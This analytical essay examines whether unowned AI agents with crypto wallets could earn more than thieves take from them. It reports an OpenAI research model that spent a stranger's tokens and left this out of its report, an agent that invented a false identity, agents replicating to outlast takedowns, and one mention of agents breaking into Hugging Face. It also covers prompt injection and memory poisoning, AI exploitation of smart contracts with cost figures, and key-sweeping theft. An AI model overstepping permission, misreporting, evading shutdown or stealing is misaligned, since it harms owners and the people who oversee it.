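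A thief who takes the trading agent's $2,000 and keeps 90 percent gains $1,800. If the agent could identify one thief in ten, it would have to make each thief it identified lose $18,000 to cancel the expected gain. An armed drug dealer can threaten a robber with much worse than that. The agent would also need money to retaliate, so it would have to keep a reserve in another wallet, and the reserve would deter thieves only if they knew about it.

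### A tax on trade

Darknet markets suggest that a lack of recourse makes trade more costly more often than it ends it. The $30 million lost at Empire was about 7 percent of the $430 million that Paganini links to the market over its lifetime. CryptoRank cites estimates of $300 million to $400 million for all trade on Abacus, so a $12 million loss would be 3 to 4 percent. These percentages leave out commissions and cheating by individual sellers, and the estimates of total trade are rough. Still, buyers and sellers evidently tolerated losses of this size.

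The same tax might be harder for an unowned agent to bear. A drug seller can raise his prices to cover it, because his customers can't buy cocaine from anyone who offers legal recourse. The agent's customers can usually go to a human, or to an agent whose owner they can sue, so it would have to cut its price to compensate them for the extra risk. If an agent earned $40 a day from customers and had the trading agent's costs of $35, a 7 percent price cut would reduce its net income from $5 to $2.20, and a 12.5 percent cut would reduce it to zero.

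Some trade would probably disappear. Few strangers would pay an unowned agent $5,000 in advance for a month's work that no program could check, and the agent would be unwise to do the work before being paid. Small jobs, work for regular customers and token swaps would survive more easily.

Escrow, ratings and small payments limit what a trading partner can take from a deal, but they don't protect the rest of the agent's balance from a thief who never meant to trade and has no reputation to lose. Drug dealers use guns and the threat of revenge against that kind of thief, while an unowned agent would have to rely mostly on being hard to rob.

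## What self-funding agents earn and what an attack costs

The $40 a day earned by the dead man's trading agent is an assumed figure. Real agents that have had to cover their own costs have mostly earned much less, and the ones that did well made their money from speculation in their own tokens. AI systems have become good at finding flaws in the programs that hold money on blockchains, and an attempt often costs only a few dollars.

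### Spore.fun's one survivor

Spore.fun is one of the few real groups of agents that hold their own wallets and pay their own bills. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent launched a token on the Solana network, promoted it on X, and used the money it raised to rent the secure hardware it ran on. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to delete itself and leave its remaining money to a common fund.

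The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. On May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. That would cover the trading agent's costs of $35 a day for almost nine years.

The money came from people betting on token prices, not from customers. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as their tokens existed. An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, did even better from attention: it got $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen after asking for money on X, and its token later reached a market value of $1 billion. Like Lobstar Wilde's trading fees, this kind of income depends on fame, which most agents can't achieve.

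Outside traders and bots, known as snipers, also took a good deal of the money. They watched the public wallets that paid for new launches. When a parent agent launched a token for its child, the snipers bought the initial supply in the same block of transactions, before ordinary buyers could get any. The price rose with each purchase, so the snipers bought at a low price and could sell to latecomers for more, while the new agent lost the buyers it needed. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which seems to mean the first round of launches, since the original agent survived.

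The developers responded by spreading the money over seven possible launches and going ahead with the one that snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers complained, so the next version launched tokens at random times, cancelled any that attracted suspicious buying, and published the address only once the buying looked normal.

Sniping isn't theft, because anyone may buy a token that is for sale. Snipers also target tokens that people launch, so the case doesn't show that they prefer agents, let alone unowned ones. But it does show that strangers profited from an agent's predictable behavior within weeks of its release. The agents also needed people to rescue them, whereas an unowned agent would have had to work out the defenses itself. It is unclear how many of the 13 descendants died because of snipers and how many because traders lost interest.

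Trolls also attacked the agents' memories. They repeated an insult to an agent until it filled the agent's stored conversations and the agent began repeating it. Spore.fun's agents used ElizaOS, the framework on which Patlan and colleagues later planted false records to redirect payments, so a thief could have tried to redirect these agents' payments in the same way.

### Six agents and a $5 book

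In *OpenLife*, a Japanese project, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) released six agents onto the open internet with no assigned task. The agents had memories, websites, X accounts and a fixed budget, but no tokens to sell, and they would stop running if the money ran out.

The starting balance was $600. No agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so on May 9 the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79 of the project, an agent called sami turned its essays into a short book and put it up for sale. On day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, which was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own and equal to eight hours of the basic income.

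Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' difficulties to both the agents themselves and the internet. The agents were good at solving problems that someone gave them but much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them alive. Websites were also designed for human users and required phone numbers or tests that only people are meant to pass. The researchers set up accounts and repaired failures, so a truly unowned agent would probably have struggled even more.

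However, these agents weren't trying very hard to make money. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Four of the six ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models outperform, and one ran on a small local model. An agent that used a current model and pursued only profit should earn more than $5 in twelve weeks.

In about twelve weeks, the six agents found one paying customer. They were easy to influence while they looked for ways to survive. One, called liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Sami built a computer game largely because a stranger on a forum asked for one. Neither mistake did much damage, and afterwards the agents began recording how far they trusted each contact. They also came across at least one scam, a fraudulent marketplace for small jobs, which one agent exposed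 and warned the others about.

### Earn or die

Paras Chopra put agents under more explicit pressure in a simulation described in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*. He told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and said they would die if they ran out of tokens, the small units of text companies use to measure how much a language model is used. The agents started with no money and would gain a million tokens for every $100 they deposited in a bitcoin wallet.

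Chopra didn't want to release such agents on the real internet, so another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, invented the responses to everything they did, such as job search results and replies to emails.

Neither agent earned anything. One believed it had only 10,000 tokens left. It avoided long projects, kept reminding itself to behave lawfully, and gave up with 418 tokens remaining. The other had a million tokens and was more persistent. It opened an account on a tipping site, transcribed five images for a possible $10, and applied for a $120 spreadsheet job. It also made up a name, birth date, address and work history for websites that asked for real ones. Nobody had approved its transcriptions when it reached Chopra's limit of 50 turns.

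Two runs are too few to estimate an income, and the zero depends on Terra's predictions of how websites and customers would behave. A more lenient simulator might have approved the $10 tip. Both agents also suspected early on that they were in a simulation. Chopra told an agent that its world was real, but this made it more suspicious. An agent that thinks its customers are imaginary may work less hard for them or cheat more readily.

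The simulation suggests a problem with small jobs. The second agent used many of its turns filling in registration forms for work worth $10. Even if it had received the tip, the money would have paid for only a tenth of its next million tokens.

### Blog posts, freelance jobs and trading

Some agents earn money when an owner sets things up for them. Qu and colleagues cite one that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through publishing platforms, or roughly ten cents a post. That wouldn't cover the trading agent's costs of $245 a week, but it could cover a cheaper agent's costs if the platforms kept paying for so many posts.

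Freelance work pays more per job, but the agent has to satisfy a client. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which AI agents attempted real freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design. One of the best agents at the time completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is mainly a low starting point.

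The success rate matters because the agent also pays for its failed attempts. If it is paid for one $200 job in 40, it earns an average of $5 per attempt and has to spend less than that on each. If it succeeds half the time, it can spend up to $100 per attempt. These figures assume that clients hire the agent and pay when it succeeds, but an agent with no identity and no access to a court can't count on either.

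The required return is a useful check on whether an agent could earn its income by trading. The dead man's agent makes $40 a day on $2,000, or 2 percent a day before costs. A program that exploits small price differences could do this by trading the same money many times a day, for example by making 0.1 percent on each of 20 trades. But it would be competing with programs that don't have to pay for a language model.

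If the agent instead made 20 percent a year, a good return for most investors, its $2,000 would earn $1.10 a day. It would need about $64,000 of capital to cover its $35 in daily costs. An agent with ordinary trading skill can therefore survive only if it holds enough money to make robbing it well worthwhile.

An agent's trading profits before costs can be misleading, and so can a list of its completed jobs. An agent might beat the market and still run out of money paying for its model calls. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field lacked comprehensive benchmarks measuring both what agents earn and what they spend.

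### One pass over 2,849 contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The pools where agents swap tokens are smart contracts, and so are the escrow programs that could protect an agent from a dishonest customer. Anyone can read a contract's code and send it commands, so a thief who finds a mistake in the code can take the money without deceiving anyone or stealing a key.

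The most useful measurement of what such a theft costs comes from a 2025 project for the AI company Anthropic. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws. Each contract's token had at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges. The researchers used copies of the blockchain so the agent could test a theft without taking real money.

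GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One contract had a calculator that token holders were meant to use to check what reward they would get. The programmer had forgotten to make it read-only, so each use credited the user with tokens. GPT-5 used it repeatedly, then sold the extra tokens for about $2,500.

The other flaw was in a contract that collected trading fees for people who launched tokens. If a creator hadn't named anyone to receive the fees, the money was in a sense ownerless, and anyone could name themselves the recipient and withdraw it. The researchers couldn't find a way to reach the developer, and four days after the AI found the flaw, a real attacker took about $1,000 in fees. Grok and Lobstar Wilde both received similar fees, though their systems had a recipient on record.

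The model calls cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. But a thief has to pay for the failures as well. If each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeed, the average cost of one successful theft is:

c / s

With c = $1.22 and s = 2/2,849, that is about $1,738. The average theft brought in $1,847, so the average profit per theft was $109. Making a profit depended on finding both flaws. If GPT-5 had found only the calculator flaw, the whole search would have lost almost $1,000.

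At these rates, a thief who kept 90 percent of what he took would need an average haul of about $1,930 to break even. The trading agent's $2,000 happens to be just above that, but the break-even figure doesn't apply directly to the agent, because its money is in a wallet rather than in a faulty contract. Planted instructions have succeeded in 0.5 percent or more of attempts against leading models. If an attempt on an agent cost the same as an attempt on a contract, the agent would be a far cheaper target than an average contract.

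### What the larger benchmarks add

Other tests start with contracts that people have already robbed or that experts know to be faulty. These tests produce much larger sums, but they leave out the main expense, which is checking contracts that turn out to be safe.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Given eight tries at each contract, the models together took $550.1 million in simulated money from 207 of them. The models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these attacks. On attacks that took place after the training data ended, the best three models together took up to $4.6 million, 92 percent of it from two contracts.

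*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 past attacks. It gave the agents the type of flaw in each contract and the function that contained it. The table shows some of the results. The third column shows how much the model took as a percentage of what the real attacker took, capped at 100 percent for each contract and then averaged over all the contracts.

| Model | Cost per contract | Average share of the real attacker's profit | Total taken in simulation |
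|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 44% | $57.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42% | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | 37% | $44.7 million |
| GLM-5.1 | $0.70 | 25% | $35.0 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20% | $10.7 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.11 | 4% | $0.2 million |

A thief could use a cheaper model. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 78 percent as much as GPT-5.5 for about 15 percent of the cost. In a separate test without the hints, GPT-5.5 identified the faulty function in about half of the contracts, at $1.30 per contract. Finding and exploiting the flaw in a contract already known to be faulty would therefore cost around $3.70.

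An attack can exploit a simple flaw. In 2023, an attacker made $8.6 million from the token SafeMoon because its contract let anyone destroy tokens that belonged to somebody else. Destroying tokens in a trading pool raises the price of the rest. If a pool holds $100,000 and 1,000 tokens, selling it 10 tokens brings in about $990. Destroying 990 of the pool's tokens first raises that to $50,000.

Such mistakes are often permanent. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in Huang and colleagues' full collection were designed so that someone could replace the code. An escrow program that no operator can control protects an unowned agent from an exit scam, but if the program has a flaw, there may be nobody who can fix it before a thief exploits it.

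*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't put together the long series of loans, approvals and trades that an attack required. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. The hints probably explain some of the difference from Huang and colleagues' figures, and Xiao and colleagues allowed several tries and supplied a tool for finding the best way to sell stolen tokens. The choice of incidents may matter too. The success rate depends a lot on the setup, and a real thief can choose whichever setup works best.

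### How fast the price is falling

AI models improved quickly on EVMbench, a test of 117 flaws from professional audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.3 percent at draining money from faulty contracts, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent just over six months later. The test used a private blockchain without the other programs that a real contract interacts with. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that checks contracts for flaws, reviewed the test and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. These errors make the exact scores less reliable, but they can't explain why a later model scored twice as high on the same test.

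Xiao and colleagues report that the amount models could steal doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but they expect the doubling to stop eventually. The total jumps whenever a model first robs one of the two richest contracts, and it can't exceed the combined amount the contracts held.

Their efficiency figures are more useful for estimating costs. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by 70.2 percent. A thief with a fixed budget could therefore carry out about 3.4 times as many thefts.

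The cost of finding flaws is falling in other software too. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. No model Xint tried could find it in May 2026. In July one found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells automated security testing, so it has a reason to publicize such results, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. But browser flaws are a risk for an agent that reads web pages all day, because a malicious page that took over the agent's computer could copy its private key even if the language model ignored every planted instruction.

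The price of a single attempt hasn't always fallen, though. Huang and colleagues paid more per contract for GPT-5.5 in 2026 than Xiao and colleagues paid for GPT-5 in 2025. The tasks were different, but newer models also tend to be worth more to a thief, who may prefer to spend the savings on better attacks. A rough range for one attempt is $0.37 to $4.45, which covers both GPT-5's pass over unknown contracts and the three models that did best with hints.

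### The wallet with a public password

Looking for an unprotected wallet is cheaper still, because checking a balance on a public ledger costs practically nothing. The OpenAI research model that used a stranger's test tokens in June 2026 didn't have to break into anything. Grigera Naón reports that the addresses it searched were linked to public recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which wallet software calculates private keys. Anyone who has a wallet's recovery phrase can spend the money in it.

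The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission. It decided that using the wallet was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished its task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this three months later, on September 25, during an audit of old runs.

The model spent a stranger's tokens, but their worthlessness factored into its decision, so it might have refused to take real money. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI still classified the spending as unauthorized. OpenAI's concern was that the model had substituted its own judgment about harm for the account holder's permission. The same habit would be particularly dangerous to an unowned agent, because a model deciding whether to take the agent's $2,000 could easily conclude that nobody would be hurt.

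On networks where tokens have value, thieves can automate this kind of search. A program called a sweeper starts with a list of leaked keys or phrases and calculates the address for each. It then watches the ledger and signs a transfer to the thief as soon as money arrives at one of the addresses. It can offer a high fee to have its transfer processed before the victim's.

One sweeper can monitor thousands of addresses at once, so adding an address costs almost nothing and even small balances are worth stealing. A thief who pays $1,738 for each successful attack on a contract would lose money stealing $20 that way, but a sweeper can profit from a wallet holding $20 as long as the network fee is lower.

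A sweeper can also keep stealing from the same victim. Suppose an agent sells market research and its wallet key leaks. The sweeper takes the balance, then each customer's payment as it arrives. The agent has to notice the theft, create a new wallet, and persuade its customers to pay there. Until then, its net income is negative.

The agent would also be harder to rescue. Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can normally revive a bankrupt agent by sending it money, even decades later. But a sweeper that has the agent's key may take each payment before the agent can spend it.

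### When stealing pays better than working

An agent that can find flaws in contracts can also exploit them. Whether a rogue agent chose honest work or theft would depend partly on its starting capital.

Suppose the trading agent turned to theft and spent its whole $2,000 searching for flaws at $1.22 per contract. It could examine about 1,640 contracts, and at GPT-5's success rate it would find on average 1.15 flaws worth about $2,125 in total. The expected profit of $125 equals its net income from 25 days of honest trading. But there would be about a 32 percent chance that it found nothing and went broke, so a cautious agent would keep trading.

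If each attempt cost half as much, the agent could examine twice as many contracts, its expected profit would rise to about $2,250, and its chance of finding nothing would fall to 10 percent. A rogue agent running on somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, might pay nothing for its attempts. It would then have little financial reason to prefer honest work unless it expected to get caught.

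Competition would limit these profits. The fees that GPT-5 found in simulation were gone four days later, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the contract with the faulty calculator and returned it to its owners. If many agents searched the same contracts, most would be too late and would still have to pay for the search. Those that succeeded would have to keep the money in their own wallets, which other thieves could attack.

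## Whether theft would outrun income: a worked calculation

An agent that earns more than it spends can use the surplus to copy itself, so a population of agents could survive even if thieves robbed many of its members, as long as new agents appeared faster than thieves ruined old ones. Nobody has measured either rate for unowned agents, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of when the two would be equal.

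### A race to copy

Suppose an agent nets $20 a day, more than most real agents have earned, and copies itself when it has saved $600. The $600 pays to set up the second agent and buy both agents their first supply of computing, so both start with empty wallets and each needs 30 days to save for its next copy. If a thief gets into an agent's wallet before then, he takes the whole balance and the agent stops for good.

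The drain rate, h, is the chance per day that an agent loses its whole balance to a thief. If h stays constant, the chance that an agent lasts the full 30 days is:

exp(−30h)

An agent's chance of getting through a month without being drained is 74 percent at a drain rate of 1 percent a day and 22 percent at 5 percent. Each agent that does so becomes two, so at 1 percent, 100 agents become about 148 after a month. At 5 percent they become 45, and even a population of 1,000 would fall to about one agent within nine months.

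The population can last only if the chance of success is above one half, which means h must stay below about 2.3 percent a day. For an agent with net income n and copying cost K, the condition is:

h < n × ln 2 / K

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Only the ratio of income to copying cost matters. If the agent netted $5 a day, like the dead man's trading agent, it could withstand a drain rate of only 0.58 percent. If copying cost $60 instead of $600, the limit would be 23 percent.

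A population below the limit can still die out through bad luck while it is small. Let s be the chance that an agent copies itself, and q the chance that its whole line eventually dies out. The line dies out if the agent fails to copy, or if it copies and both resulting lines die out, so q = (1 − s) + sq². When s is above one half, this gives q = (1 − s)/s. At a drain rate of 1 percent, a single agent's line has a 35 percent chance of dying out, but the chance that ten separate lines all die out is about 1 in 36,000.

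If 2 percent of attempts succeed, a drain rate of 2.3 percent a day requires slightly more than one attempt per agent per day. At the 0.5 percent success rate of the most resistant model in the prompt injection competition, it requires between four and five. Grok's wallet had two reported thefts in about 14 months, or roughly 0.5 percent a day, but Bankr's bot was ignoring Grok for part of that time, so this rate is a poor guide to an unprotected wallet.

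### Replication and takedown

Qu and colleagues give a similar condition for agents whose hosts or opponents keep shutting them down. They think persistence becomes practical when the rate at which an agent starts new copies exceeds the rate of takedowns:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

One copy every 30 days is 3.3 percent a day, so by this condition the illustrative population could survive losses of up to 3.3 percent a day rather than 2.3. The limit is higher because the condition assumes an agent has the same chance of copying on any day, so some agents would copy in their first week, before a thief reached them. An agent that has to save up can't copy before day 30 and must survive until then.

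A takedown destroys an agent's server but leaves the money in its wallet, so another copy that has the key can rent a new server, while a theft takes the money and leaves the server running until the next bill. An agent faces both risks, along with breakdowns like the one that silenced Lobstar Wilde. If takedowns and breakdowns together end 1 percent of agents a day, the population can withstand losing only another 1.3 percent a day to theft.

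### Which balances are worth stealing

So far the thief has attacked agents regardless of their balances. If an attempt costs him $4 and works 2 percent of the time, he spends an average of $200 per successful theft, so he loses money by attacking balances below $200. An agent that nets $20 a day is safe for its first ten days and exposed for only the next 20. The population can withstand a drain rate of about 3.5 percent during those 20 days.

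With c for the cost of an attempt and α for its chance of success, the limit becomes:

h < n × ln 2 / (K − c/α)

| Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Smallest balance worth attacking | Days exposed | Highest drain rate the population survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2% | $200 | 20 | 3.5% |
| $1 | 2% | $50 | 27.5 | 2.5% |
| $0.10 | 2% | $5 | 29.75 | 2.3% |
| $4 | 10% | $40 | 28 | 2.5% |
| $4 | 0.5% | $800 | 0 | No limit |

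At ten cents an attempt, the agent is worth robbing within hours of earning its first money. In the last row, it is never worth robbing because it copies itself and spends the money before saving $800. A resistant model therefore reduces theft in two ways, because fewer attempts succeed and thieves have less reason to try.

An agent could also keep its balance low by paying its server company in advance every nine days, so that its wallet never holds more than $180. Prepaid credit would be hard to steal, but the agent would have trouble recovering it if the company closed its account.

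Copying has a similar effect on a larger scale. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that a thief who must spend effort on each victim should ignore anyone of below-average wealth. Ten agents with $600 each are less attractive to such a thief than one agent with $6,000.

### The cost of wrong guesses

Herley has tried to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor defenses. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which he wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of guessing passwords from dogs' names. A dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those accounts are worth. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) makes the general point that a thief's average gain, counting the failures, must exceed his average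 cost, including the cost of finding victims.

The $200 cutoff assumes that every attempt targets an agent. Prompt injection doesn't work on human traders, and in the earlier example of a program that picks out bots, only about one flagged account in 20 belonged to a bot. A thief working from that list would succeed in 0.1 percent of attempts instead of 2 percent. At $4 an attempt, he would need balances above $4,000 to profit and would leave the $600 agents alone, but at ten cents an attempt the cutoff would fall to $100.

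The thief could attack only the accounts that look most like agents, but he would then miss many real ones. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calculates the most profitable policy for a thief who gains nine times the cost of an attempt when he succeeds. The thief scores people by how promising they look, and a potential victim scores higher than a non-victim 90 percent of the time. If one person in ten is a potential victim, he should attack 82 percent of the potential victims. If only one in 100 is, he should attack 34 percent of them. Making potential victims ten times rarer therefore cuts the number he robs by a factor of 24.

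Each agent should therefore be safer when agents are rare. A thief also needs examples to learn what a vulnerable agent looks like, and he can't collect many if few exist. Even with a 2 percent success rate, he has a 13 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row, which would cost him $400, and he would struggle to tell whether his method was bad or he was just unlucky. But agents that copy themselves successfully become more common and gradually lose this protection.

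Decoys could restore some of it. Herley suggests planting false victims to waste thieves' effort, and SC Media reports that the security company BeeSafe AI has used a similar tactic against human scammers. Its AI personas kept more than 1,000 conversations going for seven or eight days on average. If half of all apparent agents were decoys that ignored instructions, the cutoff at $4 an attempt would rise from $200 to $400, and the population could withstand a drain rate of 6.9 percent. At ten cents an attempt, decoys would hardly help, because the cutoff would rise only from $5 to $10.

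As a countermeasure, thieves can get the best victims to identify themselves. Herley found that 51 percent of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34 percent named other West African countries. Most people recognize this story as a scam. He argues that this suits the scammer because it puts off people who would have backed out later. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply means hours of correspondence.

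A thief could filter agents in the same way. Suppose he sends 1,000 agents a crude instruction at a cent each, then spends $4 on each of the 50 that react. If those 50 include all 20 agents he could have robbed, he spends $210 on 20 thefts, or $10.50 each instead of $200. If the crude instruction misses half of the 20, he spends $21 each. Either way, agents lose most of the protection they got from having too little money to be worth robbing.

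### When the labor disappears

*Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) argues that language models remove the reason for such filtering. If a chatbot handles the correspondence, a scammer loses little time on people who will probably back out, so he can tell a more believable story to many more people. An experiment described in Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) supports part of this. Chatbots and human scammers spent a week talking to 22 people who didn't know they were serving as victims, and by some measures the chatbots were better at building trust. The sample is small, and people who trust a scammer may still not send money.

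Attacking agents takes a thief little labor, so he has little to save there. But his attempts may get cheaper as models do, and measured costs for attacks on smart contracts already range from well under a dollar to several dollars. At ten cents an attempt, most of the protection Herley describes would be gone.

Another part of Herley's argument doesn't apply well to agents. He points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so someone who steals bank passwords needs money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be undone. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the need to recruit them limits how much the thief can steal. A thief who gets an agent to sign a cryptocurrency transfer doesn't need a mule.

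### If a robbed agent carries on

The assumption that a theft ends the agent may matter more than any other. Suppose instead that a thief empties the wallet but the agent keeps working and starts saving again from zero. Its average wait before copying is then:

(exp(30h) − 1) / h

At a drain rate of 5 percent a day, that is 70 days, and at 10 percent it is 191 days. Theft slows the population's growth but can't wipe the population out at any drain rate, because no agent dies from it.

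Which version is right depends on how the agent earns money. An agent that writes reports and has paid for a month of computing can lose its savings and keep operating. The dead man's trading agent can't, because its $2,000 is also the money it trades with. An agent whose key has leaked to a sweeper, a program that takes each payment as it arrives, can't keep operating either unless it can move its customers to a new wallet.

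Agents that survive a theft can still be taken down or break down while they save up again. If takedowns and breakdowns end 1 percent of agents a day, the population can withstand theft from about 5.9 percent of agents a day, compared with 1.3 percent when every theft is fatal. Theft alone would probably not outrun income for agents that can recover unless it was very frequent.

Keeping the money in several wallets could also turn a total loss into a partial one, because a thief who copies the key to one wallet gets only what is in it. But if he tricks the agent itself, he may get it to empty all of them.

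### Copies that fail together

The calculation so far treats thefts as independent, but copies of one agent run the same software. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the copies also share one wallet.

A shared wallet speeds up copying, because ten agents together save $600 in three days, but it also lets one theft ruin them all. Suppose a population starts with one agent, and the shared wallet has a drain rate of 1 percent a day. After a year without a theft there would be more than 100,000 agents, but the chance of avoiding theft for that long is only 2.6 percent. The average outcome is nearly 3,000 agents, but by far the most likely outcome is that none survive. A constant 1 percent rate is optimistic, since each new copy gives thieves another agent to trick.

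Separate wallets help, but one message may still work on every copy. *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (de Lima and Machado, 2026) shows that an established rule for populations whose members all face the same changing conditions also applies to colonies that grow, suffer a catastrophe and send out survivors to found new colonies. The rule uses the logarithm of the average number of offspring per colony in each generation. If the average of these logarithms over time is negative, the population is certain to die out, even if the plain average number of offspring is above one.

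Suppose that in nine months out of ten, the drain rate is 1 percent a day and the number of agents grows by a factor of 1.48 each month. In the tenth month, somebody finds a message that works on nearly all of them, and only one agent in 100 survives long enough to copy itself. The arithmetic mean of the monthly growth rates is about a third. But the nine good months multiply the population by 34 and the bad month multiplies it by 0.02, so the population shrinks by about 32 percent every ten months. If three agents in 100 survived the bad month, it would instead double.

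Correlated losses can therefore reverse a favorable answer, so variety among agents is valuable. Herley makes a similar point about human victims. In one of his examples, dividing potential victims into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, cuts the share that is profitable to attack from 34 percent to about 2 percent.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect variety to offer less protection in the future. An attack on software with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on software with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so human attackers have mostly ignored obscure software. Language models could find simple flaws in thousands of obscure programs and adapt the theft to each victim.

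That extra work wasn't always worth the money in 2025. In one of their tests, a conventional tool searched half a million emails for $1.50 and found about 300 passwords. A language model found more than 600, with fewer mistakes, but cost $60 to $100. The extra spending paid off only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. As models get cheaper, tailored attacks become worthwhile against poorer victims.

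### Thieves who leave

As thieves ruin agents, the remaining ones become harder to find. Suppose a thief pays one cent to check whether an account belongs to an agent and $4 for each attempt to rob one. If the agents hold $300 on average and 2 percent of attempts work, an attempt brings in an average of $6. That leaves $2 for searching, enough to check 200 accounts. Once fewer than one account in 200 belongs to an agent, the thief loses money. If the thieves then leave, the agents can multiply until theft is profitable again.

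Theft would then cap the number of agents but not eliminate them. The cap depends on the cost of finding agents as well as the cost of attacking them. If each attempted theft costs ten cents, searching for agents is profitable until fewer than one account in 590 belongs to an agent. If checking an account also costs only a hundredth of a cent, the threshold falls to one in 59,000.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, apply the economics of fishing to phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. Anyone can fish in open water, so new boats arrive as long as fishing pays better than other work, and fish stocks shrink until it no longer does. They argue that phishing works the same way. A cheaper method makes its first users richer, but it attracts more phishing until the average thief again earns only what he could earn elsewhere. Thieves may end up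 taking less in total because they have left fewer victims worth robbing.

The Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey produce regular cycles because the predators multiply and starve slowly. Herley and Florêncio think these equations fit phishing badly, since people can take up phishing or give it up whenever they like. The equations might fit AI thieves better, because an agent that copies itself with stolen money would multiply while victims were plentiful, and its copies might keep stealing for a while after theft had stopped paying. A small population of honest agents might not survive until the thieves' numbers fell.

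People may also keep stealing at a loss. Herley and Florêncio suggest that stories of easy money attract newcomers to phishing who overestimate what they will earn. A thief who expects 5 percent of his attempts to work, when only 2 percent will, attacks any balance above $80. He loses money on balances below $200, but he still ruins the agents he robs.

Scarcity protects agents only from thieves who target them specifically. A sweeper takes money from people and agents alike, so if agents became rare, its operator would still profit from people and have no reason to switch it off. The feedback between scarcity and theft would then fail, and a high drain rate could wipe out the agents.

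### Thieves who keep their victims alive

Suppose a thief has copied the key of an agent that has $500 and earns a net $20 a day. He can take the $500 now, or leave the agent running and take $15 a day. If there is a 2.3 percent chance each day that another thief will empty the wallet, the daily theft lasts 43 days on average and brings him about $650. If the chance is 5 percent, it lasts 20 days on average and brings him $300, so he would do better to take the $500.

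Competition therefore favors stealing quickly, just as boats in an open fishery catch young fish because other boats would take any they left to grow. But a thief might be able to keep other thieves out by moving the money to a new wallet and fixing the flaw that let him in. He would then have a reason to let the agent copy itself. If he took nothing for five months and nobody interfered, he would have 32 agents netting a total of $640 a day.

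The agents would survive and keep earning, but somebody else would collect the income. That person would in effect own the agents, and might defend them better than they could defend themselves. This reverses the answer about how many agents survive, and makes the answer about who ends up with the money worse.

### Which agents are left

Agents also differ, and their copies inherit the differences. Suppose a population has 900 careless agents with a drain rate of 5 percent a day and 100 careful ones with a rate of 1 percent. Checking every payment costs the careful agents $5 a day, so they net $15 a day and need 40 days to copy themselves.

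After 120 days, about 36 careless agents remain, while the number of careful ones has grown to about 241. The total population has fallen by nearly three quarters, so anyone counting only the total might conclude that theft was outrunning income. By day 240, even if no agent learns anything, there would be about 580 careful agents and perhaps one careless one.

Caution can be worth a large loss of income. With a drain rate of 1 percent, agents can sustain their numbers on any income above about $8.70 a day, less than half of what the careless agents earn. So even if theft would outrun income for careless agents, the population could survive, provided it includes careful agents from the start or they arise before it dies out. But if most of the survivors descend from a few careful agents, they will probably have the same remaining weaknesses, and one new attack could ruin them together.

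Selection could also favor crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may drift into illegal work if it finds that crime pays more. They think training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not remove it. Even if no agent changed its behavior, agents that were criminal from the start could become more common by copying themselves sooner than the others.

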